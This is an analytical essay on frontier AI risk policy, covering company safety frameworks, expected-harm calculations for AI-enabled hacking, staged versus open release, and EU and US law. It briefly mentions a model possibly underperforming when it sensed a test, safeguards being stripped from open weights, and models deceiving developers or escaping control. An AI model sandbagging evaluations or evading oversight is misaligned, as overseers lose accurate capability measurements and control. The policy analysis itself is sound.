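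In Anthropic's defence, its old promise was already conditional, since version 2.2 allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same capability without equivalent ones. The research centre GovAI also thinks it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't keep. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the new reports, though these still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. It also expresses concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. GovAI is right that an empty promise is worse than none, but that doesn't help anyone who relied on the promise while it stood, such as a lawmaker who thought regulation could wait.

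In early December 2026, version 3.4 was still the current one on Anthropic's policy page. It contains some commitments to delay, all of which depend on competitors. They apply once Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research, or in the first case is about to have one:

| What Anthropic knows about competitors | What it commits to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
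| Strong evidence that all who have or will soon have one can make that argument | Delay until its own protection is at least as good |
| One of them has weak safeguards, or the evidence is unclear | No commitment to delay |

One careless competitor is therefore enough to remove the duty, as is uncertainty about what competitors are doing. Anthropic may still pause when it has no duty to. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported in November that the company had activated part of the policy.

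### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research group SaferAI, is the most detailed comparison of these rules. The researchers gave each framework a score from 0 to 100% on each of the 65 criteria. A criterion that a framework never mentions gets 0, and "we may" earns less than "we will". One researcher scored three of the four areas and another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. The four areas count equally:

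| Company | Governance | Reducing risks | Analysing risks | Finding risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
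| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. So the low scores don't come only from holding a young industry to aviation standards.

The scores rate companies' written frameworks, not whether the companies follow them. A company can score well for having a threshold even if the threshold is far too high. SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that came third, and the criteria build on a proposal by some of the same researchers. Some scores are also out of date. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, and Google lost marks for having only one level in most areas, which version 3.1 of Google's framework partly corrects.

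No company's framework specifies how likely a harm of a given severity may be before the risk becomes unacceptable. OpenAI defines severe harm with numbers but gives no probability. No company scored above 10% for numerical safeguard targets, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Without these figures, companies can easily change their thresholds. xAI included specific capability thresholds in its draft framework but left them out of the final version in August 2025. Its model Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

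### Starting from the acceptable risk

Other dangerous industries often start by setting a numerical limit on acceptable risk. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For each plant, the UK's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

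Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose a similar approach for AI. A company or regulator would first choose a harm and set a limit on its risk, for example that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. It would then map the steps from the model's abilities to that harm, and set the capability threshold at the highest level of ability that keeps the risk within the limit. It could use the same map to identify safeguards that would bring the risk back down.

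Fixing the limit before testing makes it harder for a company to decide afterward that whatever risk it found is acceptable. It also lets people compare dangers. If one safeguard prevents ten times as much expected harm as another for the same money, the company knows to buy that one first.

But estimates of AI risk are very unreliable, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to produce low ones. Someone also has to decide how much risk to accept for a given benefit. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the best claim to make that choice, which seems right, since most of the people at risk never agreed to bear it. For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, with risk limits informing those thresholds but not mechanically determining them.

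### A formula for added harm

Anterola and colleagues turn this approach into a calculation. Expected harm is the number of attempts a year (*N*), times the chance that an attempt succeeds (*P*), times the harm from each success (*h*). Subtracting the harm without AI gives the added harm, which an exposure factor *s* then adjusts for the type of access:

added harm = *s* × (*N*₁ × *P*₁ × *h*₁ − *N*₀ × *P*₀ × *h*₀)

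The 1s mark values with AI, and the 0s mark values without it. Public hosted access has an exposure factor of 1. The paper sums the results over different kinds of attack.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 serious attempts a year to break into hospitals' computers, and each success costs $10 million. Without the flaw-finding model, 2% succeed, so the expected harm is $200 million a year. With the model publicly available, 3% succeed and the expected harm is $300 million, so the model adds $100 million a year.

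Now suppose a regulator allows one model to add at most $50 million a year. Each percentage point of extra success costs $100 million under public access, so the limit also fixes how much extra success is allowed:

| Access | Exposure factor | Added harm a year | Rise in success rate that reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted access | 0.2 | $20 million | 2.5 points |
| Public hosted access | 1 | $100 million | 0.5 points |
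| Open weights | 1.5 | $150 million | 0.33 points |

The developer may give the model to vetted defenders but not to the public. One limit on harm has produced three capability thresholds, one for each type of access. The limit also sets a target for the vetting, which has to cut exposure to at most half that of public access.

The result changes if the model also encourages more people to try. With 1,500 attempts, the added harm is $250 million under public access, and under trusted access it uses up the whole $50 million.

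(In the paper's general equation, the exposure factor appears to multiply all the harm that occurs with AI. Here that would give $60 million for trusted access, less than the $200 million that criminals cause without any model. The paper's own tables apply the factor to the added harm, as above.)

### The result for hacking

The paper starts its cyber estimate from worldwide cybercrime losses of about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It divides these losses among ten kinds of attack, from phishing to national-scale sabotage, and estimates what a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add.

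For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, and that AI adds 10% more. They take the 60% success rate from Mythos's results in the simulated network, and put the cost of each success at $4 million:

5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

This counts only the new attempts. It assumes that 50% of existing attempts succeed and that the model doesn't help those attackers. If their success rate also rose to 60%, the added harm would be $32 billion.

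For all ten kinds of attack together, the results are:

| Access | Exposure factor | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.6 | $39.3 billion |
| Trusted access | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The paper compares these figures with limits of $1 billion and $500 million. It concludes that, as of June 2026, public access to the most advanced models was above the acceptable range and only internal use was clearly within it. Trusted access is below both limits in the table, but the paper doesn't count it as clearly acceptable because the exposure factors are guesses. With the factor of 0.2 from the hospital example, trusted access would add $13.6 billion.

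They suggest using the result as a target for auditors. To stay below $1 billion, vetting and other safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level, or 0.74% for the stricter limit. A company could then test whether its vetting meets the target, for example by measuring how often impostors get through.

The dollar figures are less reliable. The $1 billion figure comes from California's SB 53, where it applies to a single incident, but the estimate is a year's total of mostly small crimes. The estimate also leaves out any benefit to defenders. If AI-assisted defence cancelled three-quarters of the added phishing, fraud and other common crime, the total would still be $30.7 billion.

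A bigger problem is that about $49.9 billion of the total does not depend on the simulated network attack. With the other assumptions unchanged, the total for a model that never completed the attack would still be about fifty times the $1 billion limit. Models like that had been public for years, so either public access to them was already unacceptable or the estimates for common crime are much too high.

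The proposed threshold avoids the dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the whole simulated attack at all, using a fixed amount of computing. To avoid acting on one lucky run, the proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval chosen, one success in ten tries gives a 95% interval that starts at about 0.25%, so a single lucky run would be enough. Requiring the interval to start above 5% would fix this. Mythos, with six successes in ten, would still cross the threshold because its interval starts at about 26%, while GPT-5.5, with two, would need more trials.

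### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues couldn't produce an equivalent figure for biological weapons. Cybercrime is common enough that researchers can eventually identify bad estimates by comparing them with data. Sophisticated biological attacks have hardly ever happened, so experts can give opinions on how often people try, how often they succeed and how many die, but nobody can check those opinions against a record of attacks.

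The paper divides an attack into six stages, from choosing a pathogen to avoiding detection, and multiplies the chances of completing each to get the overall chance of success. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of planning an attack correctly and a 1% chance of completing all the later stages, which gives an overall chance of 0.5%. A model that made the planning perfect would raise the overall chance only to 1%, while one that made the laboratory work and delivery easy could raise it to almost 50%.

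Most tests measure knowledge, which matters most in the early stages. On one test of practical virology, the best models score about 52%, compared with 22% for experts, but that doesn't show how many novices could complete the later stages with a model's help. Studies of the whole process are scarce and hard to interpret. In Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4 multiplied people's scores on written protocols by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the company's warning level of 2. Testers then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. This could be noise, since the samples were small, or the model may have performed below its ability in response to signs that it was being tested.

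Multiplying the probabilities of each stage can also understate the danger, because an attacker may have more than one way to complete a stage. If there are two independent ways, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%. Automated laboratories may also weaken the practical barriers that now hold novices back.

The paper therefore describes a preferred threshold, which would apply when experts' estimates, including their uncertainty, showed that a model's help with the hardest stages raised the chance of success by a factor fixed in advance, perhaps two. Nobody has yet collected those estimates in a form that all companies accept.

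### Where each rule goes wrong

A capability threshold doesn't depend on who will use the model. The flaw-finding model is rated High whether the developer gives it to 50 browser maintainers or to everyone with an internet connection. Companies consider access later, when they judge the safeguards, but they can't use the threshold to work out how much restriction is enough. The expected-harm formula at least gives an answer that somebody can check.

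But the formula multiplies guesses. If the number of attempts, the rise in success and the cost of each attack could each be three times too high or too low, the $100 million in the hospital example could be anything from $3.7 million to $2.7 billion. A company that wanted to stay under $50 million could do so without lying, by choosing estimates from the lower end of three reasonable ranges.

Rare catastrophes make expected harm even harder to estimate. Suppose public access to the model also created a one in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that did $10 trillion in damage. That would add $1 billion to the expected harm, ten times as much as all the attacks on hospitals. If the chance were one in a million, it would add only $10 million. Nobody can tell these two probabilities apart by testing a model. Yet, assuming the same exposure factor of 0.2, even trusted access would exceed the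 limit at the higher probability, while it would stay within the limit at the lower one.

Averages also don't distinguish steady losses from ruin. A guaranteed loss of $100 million a year and a one in 100,000 annual chance of losing $10 trillion have the same expected cost, but a country can insure itself against only the first. Koessler and colleagues define risk limits by likelihood and severity together, which allows a separate, much stricter limit on catastrophes.

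Somebody would still have to show that a model met the stricter limit. Airlines have long flight records, but AI developers have no such record for attacks that have never happened. A capability threshold is the better rule for those attacks because it requires safeguards as soon as a model shows the ability, even if people still disagree about the odds. Expected harm works better for fraud and ransomware, where insurers and police can correct the figures each year. The developer of the flaw-finding model could use expected harm to decide how strict the vetting must be, but apply the strongest safeguards if the model can attack a power grid, whatever the calculation shows.

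## Whom withholding delays: hosted, staged and open release compared

Developers usually defend withholding as a way to gain time. If the developer of the flaw-finding model keeps its weights private for a year, hospitals have a year to repair their software before any criminal can download the model. The exposure factor in the expected-harm formula accounts for this by falling as access tightens. But the formula uses the same factor for all attackers, even though a foreign intelligence service may steal the weights or build its own model. A small hospital can do neither and has to wait for access.

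Withholding a capability could do more harm than good if it mostly delays defenders. Daniel Commey models this objection mathematically in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, and his results support neither side completely.

### Three groups and four policies

Commey considers three groups:

- sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, who can look for another route to the same capability
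- opportunistic attackers, who would misuse a model only if it were easy to get
- defenders, spread across many organisations

A *substitute* is any other model that is good enough for the task. Sophisticated attackers might steal one, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, buy access through a middleman or download a competitor's model. Because the time needed to get a substitute is uncertain, Commey gives each group a constant success rate, λ (lambda), which makes the average wait 1/λ years. The rate is 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers, who wait about 1.05 years on average, and 0.70 a year for defenders, who wait about 1.43 years. These rates, like all the model's inputs, are illustrative.

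The developer chooses one of four policies:

| Policy | Everyday benefit per year | Opportunistic misuse per year | Irreversible loss | Overall welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access, hosted or limited to approved users | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | −1.459 |
| Defender-first window, then open weights with safeguards | 0.17, then 0.34 | 0.02, then 0.24 | 0.38, on release | −1.067 |
| Open weights with safeguards, at once | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.38 | −1.112 |
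| Open weights with few restrictions, at once | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.52 | −1.955 |

The units are arbitrary, so only the comparisons matter. Welfare also includes harm from sophisticated attackers, which grows at an increasing rate as the gap between their abilities and the defenders' widens. The defender-first window gives slightly higher welfare than the other options here, with public release after 1.72 years.

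### Who finds a substitute first

To compare the groups, Commey adds up the time each one has a substitute while the developer restricts its own model. Later years count for less, at a discount rate ρ (rho) of 0.35, so access a year from now counts about 70% as much as access today. A group's total discounted access is:

*A* = λ ÷ (ρ × (λ + ρ))

This gives 2.09 years for sophisticated attackers and 1.90 for defenders, out of a possible 2.86. The formula's value rises with λ, so restriction favours the attackers exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

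That is the strongest result for the critics of withholding, but it doesn't justify release. It compares two groups under restriction and leaves out what release would give to each. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), which is also how much immediate release would raise its chance of having the capability by then. After one year:

| Group | Chance of having a substitute if the developer withholds | Increase from immediate release |
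|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Close to 0 | Almost 100 points |

Release helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers, but it helps opportunistic attackers most. For the flaw-finding model, the opportunistic attackers might be thousands of small-time criminals who could never have stolen the weights.

The same access can also be worth more to one side. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to attackers. As a result, release adds slightly more to attackers' abilities (0.68) than to defenders' (0.61).

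### How an irreversible loss changes the ranking

Welfare under each policy is the discounted total of yearly benefits minus yearly harm, with one further subtraction:

*W* = ∫ e^(−ρ*t*) (*b* − *H*) d*t* − *I*

Here *b* is the yearly benefit, *H* is the yearly harm, and *I* is a one-time expected loss. For open weights, *I* covers lasting damage that occurs because nobody can recall the copies. Ordinary misuse is already part of *H*.

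A simplified version, in which harm rises in a straight line, shows how much *I* can matter. Suppose sophisticated attackers would do $100 million of damage if they had the flaw-finding model from the first day, with later damage discounted. At a rate of 0.95, they would do λ/(λ + ρ), or 73%, of that damage anyway with substitutes, so withholding would prevent only $27 million.

Suppose also that, before counting harm from sophisticated attackers, open release is worth $40 million more than controlled access. This figure includes better-protected hospitals and other benefits, minus the extra opportunistic misuse. Once sophisticated attackers are counted, open release is ahead by $13 million. If publishing the weights also causes an irreversible loss of $20 million, controlled access is ahead by $7 million.

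| Irreversible loss from release | Release is better if attackers' average wait is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 years |
| $20 million | 8.6 months |
| More than $40 million | Never |

Release can still be the wrong choice even if attackers already have a substitute and withholding therefore wouldn't delay them. But the size of *I* is mostly guesswork. If publishing the weights created the one in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion attack discussed earlier, that would add $1 billion to *I* and outweigh everything else in the example.

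In the full model, controlled access would become preferable to immediate safeguarded release if the irreversible loss rose from 0.38 to about 0.73. It would become preferable to the 1.72-year window only if the loss reached about 1.1, because the loss comes later under the window and Commey discounts it.

### The defender-first window

With a defender-first window, the developer gives the flaw-finding model to selected defenders and publishes the weights on a date set in advance. The early copy gives them an exclusive head start only if they finish protecting themselves before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before public release. If defenders finish at a rate of μ (mu) a year and the window lasts τ (tau) years, the chance of success is:

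μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first part is the chance that, with no deadline, defenders finish before attackers find a substitute. The second is the chance that at least one side succeeds before the deadline.

Suppose hospitals need three months on average, so μ is 4. With attackers at 0.95 a year and a six-month window, the chance is 0.808 × 0.916, or about 74%. It depends heavily on how fast the hospitals work:

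| Average time hospitals need | Chance with a six-month window | Chance with no deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 93% | 93% |
| 3 months | 74% | 81% |
| 6 months | 52% | 68% |
| 12 months | 32% | 51% |

For hospitals that need three months to install repairs, extending the window from six months to a year raises the chance of finishing in time to only 80%. Cutting the work to one month raises it to 93%. A developer with money to spend on safety might therefore do more good by paying engineers to install repairs than by postponing release.

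The formula describes one typical hospital, and a country's results could be well above or below 74%. Suppose 1,000 hospitals all get early access and finish independently. There is a 62% chance that attackers find no substitute in six months, in which case about 865 hospitals will be ready when the weights come out. But if attackers find one after a month, only about 280 will be ready, and the other 720 will be exposed at the same time.

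Early access may also miss many of the organisations that need it. In Commey's baseline, selected defenders have less than half the protective reach that defenders have under public release. A programme for the 50 largest hospital groups could meet its deadline and still leave every small clinic unprotected.

The case for the window is stronger under a rival model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats release as a game in which the developer moves first, then attackers and defenders race to exploit or repair the same flaws. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a repair, test it, send it out and wait for users to install it, while attackers need only a working exploit. This imbalance remains when both sides get a better AI model at the same time. As the shared AI model improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and defenders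 end up hardly better off.

Giving the newer model to defenders first lowers the frequency again. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos, the best early-access period is about 168 days when there are two flaws to repair and about half that when there is only one. These lengths are rough because the developer's cost of waiting is assumed and the success rates come from five AI-generated expert personas.

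The bigger difference from Commey's model is that attackers can't get the new AI model until the developer releases it. Landolt and colleagues use an industry average of 63 days to install repairs. With that figure and a 168-day window, Commey's formula gives defenders an 82% chance of finishing first if attackers wait 1.05 years on average, and 72% if they wait six months.

### How long attackers really wait

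The best available clue to the attackers' rate is the UK government's AI Security Institute paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares open and closed models on short hacking tasks and longer simulated attacks. In July 2026, the best open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

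Later measurements are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that an open model released in November matched a closed one from June on three new simulated networks.

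If attackers' average wait is six months instead of 1.05 years, the chance in the hospital example falls from 74% to 63%. But an attacker's wait may be shorter or longer than the gap between two models' release dates. A thief may get a model much sooner, while a gang may be unable to run a large one after downloading it. The developer of Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it.

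Hospitals have the same problem with hardware, so publishing weights doesn't immediately protect them. When Commey adds delays between release and effective use, immediate safeguarded release beats the defender-first window only if defenders start using the model effectively sooner than sophisticated attackers do. Hospitals that have to buy chips and get approval to change their systems probably won't.

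In Commey's model, controlled access keeps opportunistic misuse low forever. But once another company publishes an equally good AI model, even small-time criminals can download it. Controlled access would then prevent much less misuse than it does in Commey's model.

### What 2,048 settings show

Because nobody knows the right inputs, Commey tried 2,048 combinations of 13 of them, including the speed of substitution, the effect of safeguards and the size of irreversible losses. He then repeated the exercise with narrower and wider ranges. The table shows how often each policy came out best:

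| Policy | Main ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With the narrower ranges, controlled access won only 7.7% of the time and lightly restricted weights 0.5%. An author who preferred controlled access could therefore make it look four times as successful by choosing wider ranges. Commey says these shares aren't probabilities, so the 43.6% isn't the chance that open release is right. Some wins were also tiny. In the main study, 118 of the defender-first window's 642 wins were by less than 0.01, compared with a typical margin of 0.227.

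How the results vary across settings is more informative than the totals. Controlled access came out best in 2.5% of settings when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. Its share changed less with how quickly attackers could find substitutes, falling from 25.3% in the slowest quarter to 12.9% in the fastest. So the number of people who could misuse a model only if it were public may matter more than how long withholding delays a foreign government.

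The baseline ranking also depends on two generous assumptions about open weights. One is that safeguarded weights bring more than four times the everyday benefit of controlled access. If that advantage is halved and everything else stays at the baseline, controlled access ranks above immediate safeguarded release.

The other is that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, even though sophisticated attackers can remove them. If they deter less than about 42%, controlled access is again the better option. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to expect a low figure. One skilled team can strip out a model's safeguards and publish the unsafe version, which people with no special skill can then download. For the flaw-finding model, the 62% might hold for only a few days.

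### The case for open weights

Since so much depends on the everyday benefits, it matters whether they require publication. Defenders of openness point to outside scrutiny, privacy and competition.

Researchers with a model's weights can examine its internal workings, which they can't do through a chat window. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, which publishes its own models, notes that researchers learned this way that refusal training is shallow. For example, they found they could remove refusals by changing a single direction in a model's internal activity. Outsiders could similarly discover that the flaw-finding model misses a whole class of flaws in medical devices.

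But the developer could let vetted researchers study the weights without publishing them. However, it might reject the critics most likely to find something embarrassing.

Privacy is a stronger argument for the flaw-finding model. A hospital that uses a hosted version may have to send its source code and a list of its unrepaired flaws to an outside company. After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions. Commey recounts that commercial hosted models refused because the material contained real attack commands. Staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company.

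Even here, the hospital needs a copy it can run itself, but that doesn't necessarily require releasing the model to the public. A developer could give approved incident-response teams a private copy, or access to an emergency mode of the hosted model that refuses fewer requests. Hugging Face recommended that organisations prepare a vetted model of their own in advance. Anyone who hasn't been vetted would be left out, probably including many small clinics.

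Competition is the hardest benefit to get without publishing a model's weights. Anyone can offer a service based on open weights, so a hospital can change supplier, and no developer can withdraw the model or raise its price. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, but $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open models. Defenders could test their own networks at these prices, but low prices also help criminals.

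Much of this benefit doesn't require the most dangerous model to be open, because a slightly weaker open model can hold down prices for writing, programming and routine security checks. Companies' commercial interests also make both sides' arguments less reliable. A developer that sells hosted access profits from restriction whether or not it makes anyone safer, while one that publishes weights may want to undercut a competitor's product and leave other people to deal with the harm from misuse.

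### Releasing in tiers

These benefits don't all require the same degree of access, so a developer needn't choose between a hosted model and a free download. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose making openness depend on demonstrated safety:

| Model | Access |
|---|---|
| Low risk | Open weights |
| Above a safety threshold, with clear scientific benefits | Downloads for verified researchers |
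| Research that doesn't need the weights | Use in a closed environment |
| Impossible to release safely | No release |

The downloads would work like the controlled databases that hold people's genetic data. Government AI safety institutes would help develop common thresholds and tests. Common rules matter because a company may achieve little by restricting its model if others don't restrict theirs. In 2025, Anthropic flagged a possible weapons risk in Claude Opus 4, while DeepSeek offered a model with higher overall benchmark scores as a free download.

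The second tier is the weakest because a verified researcher who downloads the flaw-finding model has a complete copy, and one careless or dishonest person among hundreds could make it public. Meta's LLaMA-1, one of the leaked models mentioned earlier, was first released to approved researchers. Letting researchers use the flaw-finding model in a closed environment would be safer, and most could do their work without taking a copy away.

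Tse and colleagues, who work for the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.ai, use three zones instead. In the green zone, a developer may publish the weights because the risk is acceptable even after someone has maliciously retrained the model. In the yellow zone, release is staged or restricted, and in the red zone there is no release until a new assessment. The green test is good because it assumes that removable safeguards are already gone. The flaw-finding model would fail it if a version without refusals could attack hospitals. But the framework sets no figure for acceptable risk, so two developers could put the same model in different zones.

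Thinking Machines would widen access in steps, from hosted use by defenders to customised versions for vetted users, then monitored public access and perhaps open weights. At each step, it would choose "the most open option the evidence supports". It trained versions of its own model, Inkling, to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open models gave. This check is sensible for a model behind the frontier, but the flaw-finding model would fail it if no open model were as good at finding flaws.

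Commey's window ends in publication on a fixed date, whereas the later tiers of a tiered release depend on evidence. If only 600 of 1,000 hospitals have installed their repairs after six months, publishing then exposes the other 400. Commey therefore recommends tying release to milestones such as tested repairs and protected systems. If hospitals take three months on average to install repairs, and all of them take part, about 90% will have finished after seven months.

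Milestones could also let the slowest hospitals delay everyone else indefinitely. The developer of the flaw-finding model could set a date to review its decision to withhold the model, and review it sooner if an equally capable open model appears. Withholding would then no longer keep the capability from anyone able to download and run the open model, so the developer would need a different reason to continue.

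## What laws and regulators require

A developer that withholds the flaw-finding model today does so mostly under its own rules. The European Union and three American states have put parts of such rules into law, but none of them makes a developer get approval before releasing a general-purpose model:

| Law | Who has the main duties | What they must do | Can a regulator stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
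| EU AI Act | Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Not in advance, but the European Commission can have a model restricted or recalled |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model | No |
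| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers, again above $500 million | Publish a framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | No |

An *operation* is one arithmetic step in training. Developers can count operations before testing a model, so the count is a convenient trigger for legal duties, but it is a poor guide to danger. If training the flaw-finding model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the heavier European duties would apply and California's would not, although the model could attack hospitals in either place.

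The computing limits also become outdated as training gets more efficient. At the lower of the rates Barnett cites, the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train now would need about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below both limits. The Commission can add a model trained with less computing to its list. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

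### The European duties

The AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of models with *systemic risk*, meaning a significant effect on the EU market through a model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society. The Act does not quantify "significant". A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the training-compute threshold, or of learning that it will, so the Commission may learn of a model well before its release.

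The Act says little about how to assess these risks. A code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the detail. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way.

Under the code, a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable in four steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.
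2. It defines tiers for each risk, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's present level.
3. It tests the model and judges, with a safety margin, whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable.
4. It goes ahead only if they are. Otherwise it adds safeguards, restricts the model or withdraws it.

The provider chooses the tiers and decides what "acceptable" means, but the Commission can question those choices. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

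These powers work much better on hosted models than on open ones. If a developer had published the flaw-finding model's weights, it could stop offering them for download but could do little about existing copies.

### How OpenAI decides that a risk is acceptable

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers both the European code and SB 53. Before deployment, OpenAI compares a model's test results with the framework's tiers, considers how likely and how large the remaining harm is, and judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. If the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further safeguards reduce it to that level.

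If OpenAI accepts the risk, it records why, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate those reasons. For the flaw-finding model, one such condition might be someone finding a jailbreak that works on every kind of request. This is probably the most useful part of the process, because the company has to say, before anything goes wrong, what would change its mind.

OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for every compulsory risk except manipulation, but does not say what level of either is acceptable. Its decision on whether a model has reached a threshold is also partly a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. The top two hacking tiers closely follow the High and Critical levels of its Preparedness Framework. The code has therefore brought OpenAI's existing criteria into a legal framework without making them much more precise.

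OpenAI also reconsiders its report on its most capable models every six months. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code, or if a more capable model is due in less than a month. The last exception avoids work that would soon be out of date, but people may keep using the older model for a year, and the new one may be delayed.

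OpenAI names the Governance Framework as its official framework under SB 53, and California can penalise a company for breaking its official framework. OpenAI keeps the older Preparedness Framework separate, for practices that go beyond what the law requires. In it, OpenAI promises to halt development if AI self-improvement reaches the Critical level. The Governance Framework doesn't explicitly include this promise, so California probably couldn't enforce the promise in the same way.

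### State laws make companies keep their own rules

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that covers its capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of its model weights and how it makes decisions. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, it must send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

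The state doesn't set the thresholds, but it requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish. This makes voluntary promises legally binding, which gives companies a reason to make vague ones. A developer that promises outside experts two weeks with the flaw-finding model and releases it after ten days has broken the law, but one that promises to consult experts "where appropriate" and tests the model for one afternoon probably hasn't. Either company can change its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

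California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while the European maximum for a company with $50 billion in yearly sales would be $1.5 billion. A company that size would probably worry more about a public finding that it broke its commitments than about California's fine.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrower than the harm figures suggest. The model has to do one of three things:

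- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

If a gang directs the flaw-finding model step by step and 400 hospital patients die, the attack seems to fall outside all three. If the gang types one sentence and lets the model do the rest, the attack falls within the second. The distinction makes some sense for a law about what AI does by itself, but the harm is the same in both cases. OpenAI's Governance Framework covers both, because the European code also covers help that AI gives to human attackers.

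SB 53 is stricter than many company policies about what counts as added harm. It excludes risks from information only if people can already get that information in much the same form from a source other than a *foundation model*, the general kind of model behind today's chatbots. A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous instructions by showing that a competitor's chatbot already gives them. This works like OpenAI's 2021 baseline and avoids the problem of five companies each adding a little harm.

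Developers must report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this. Developers might therefore not have to report a model that left its test environment and broke into another company's systems without hurting or deceiving anyone.

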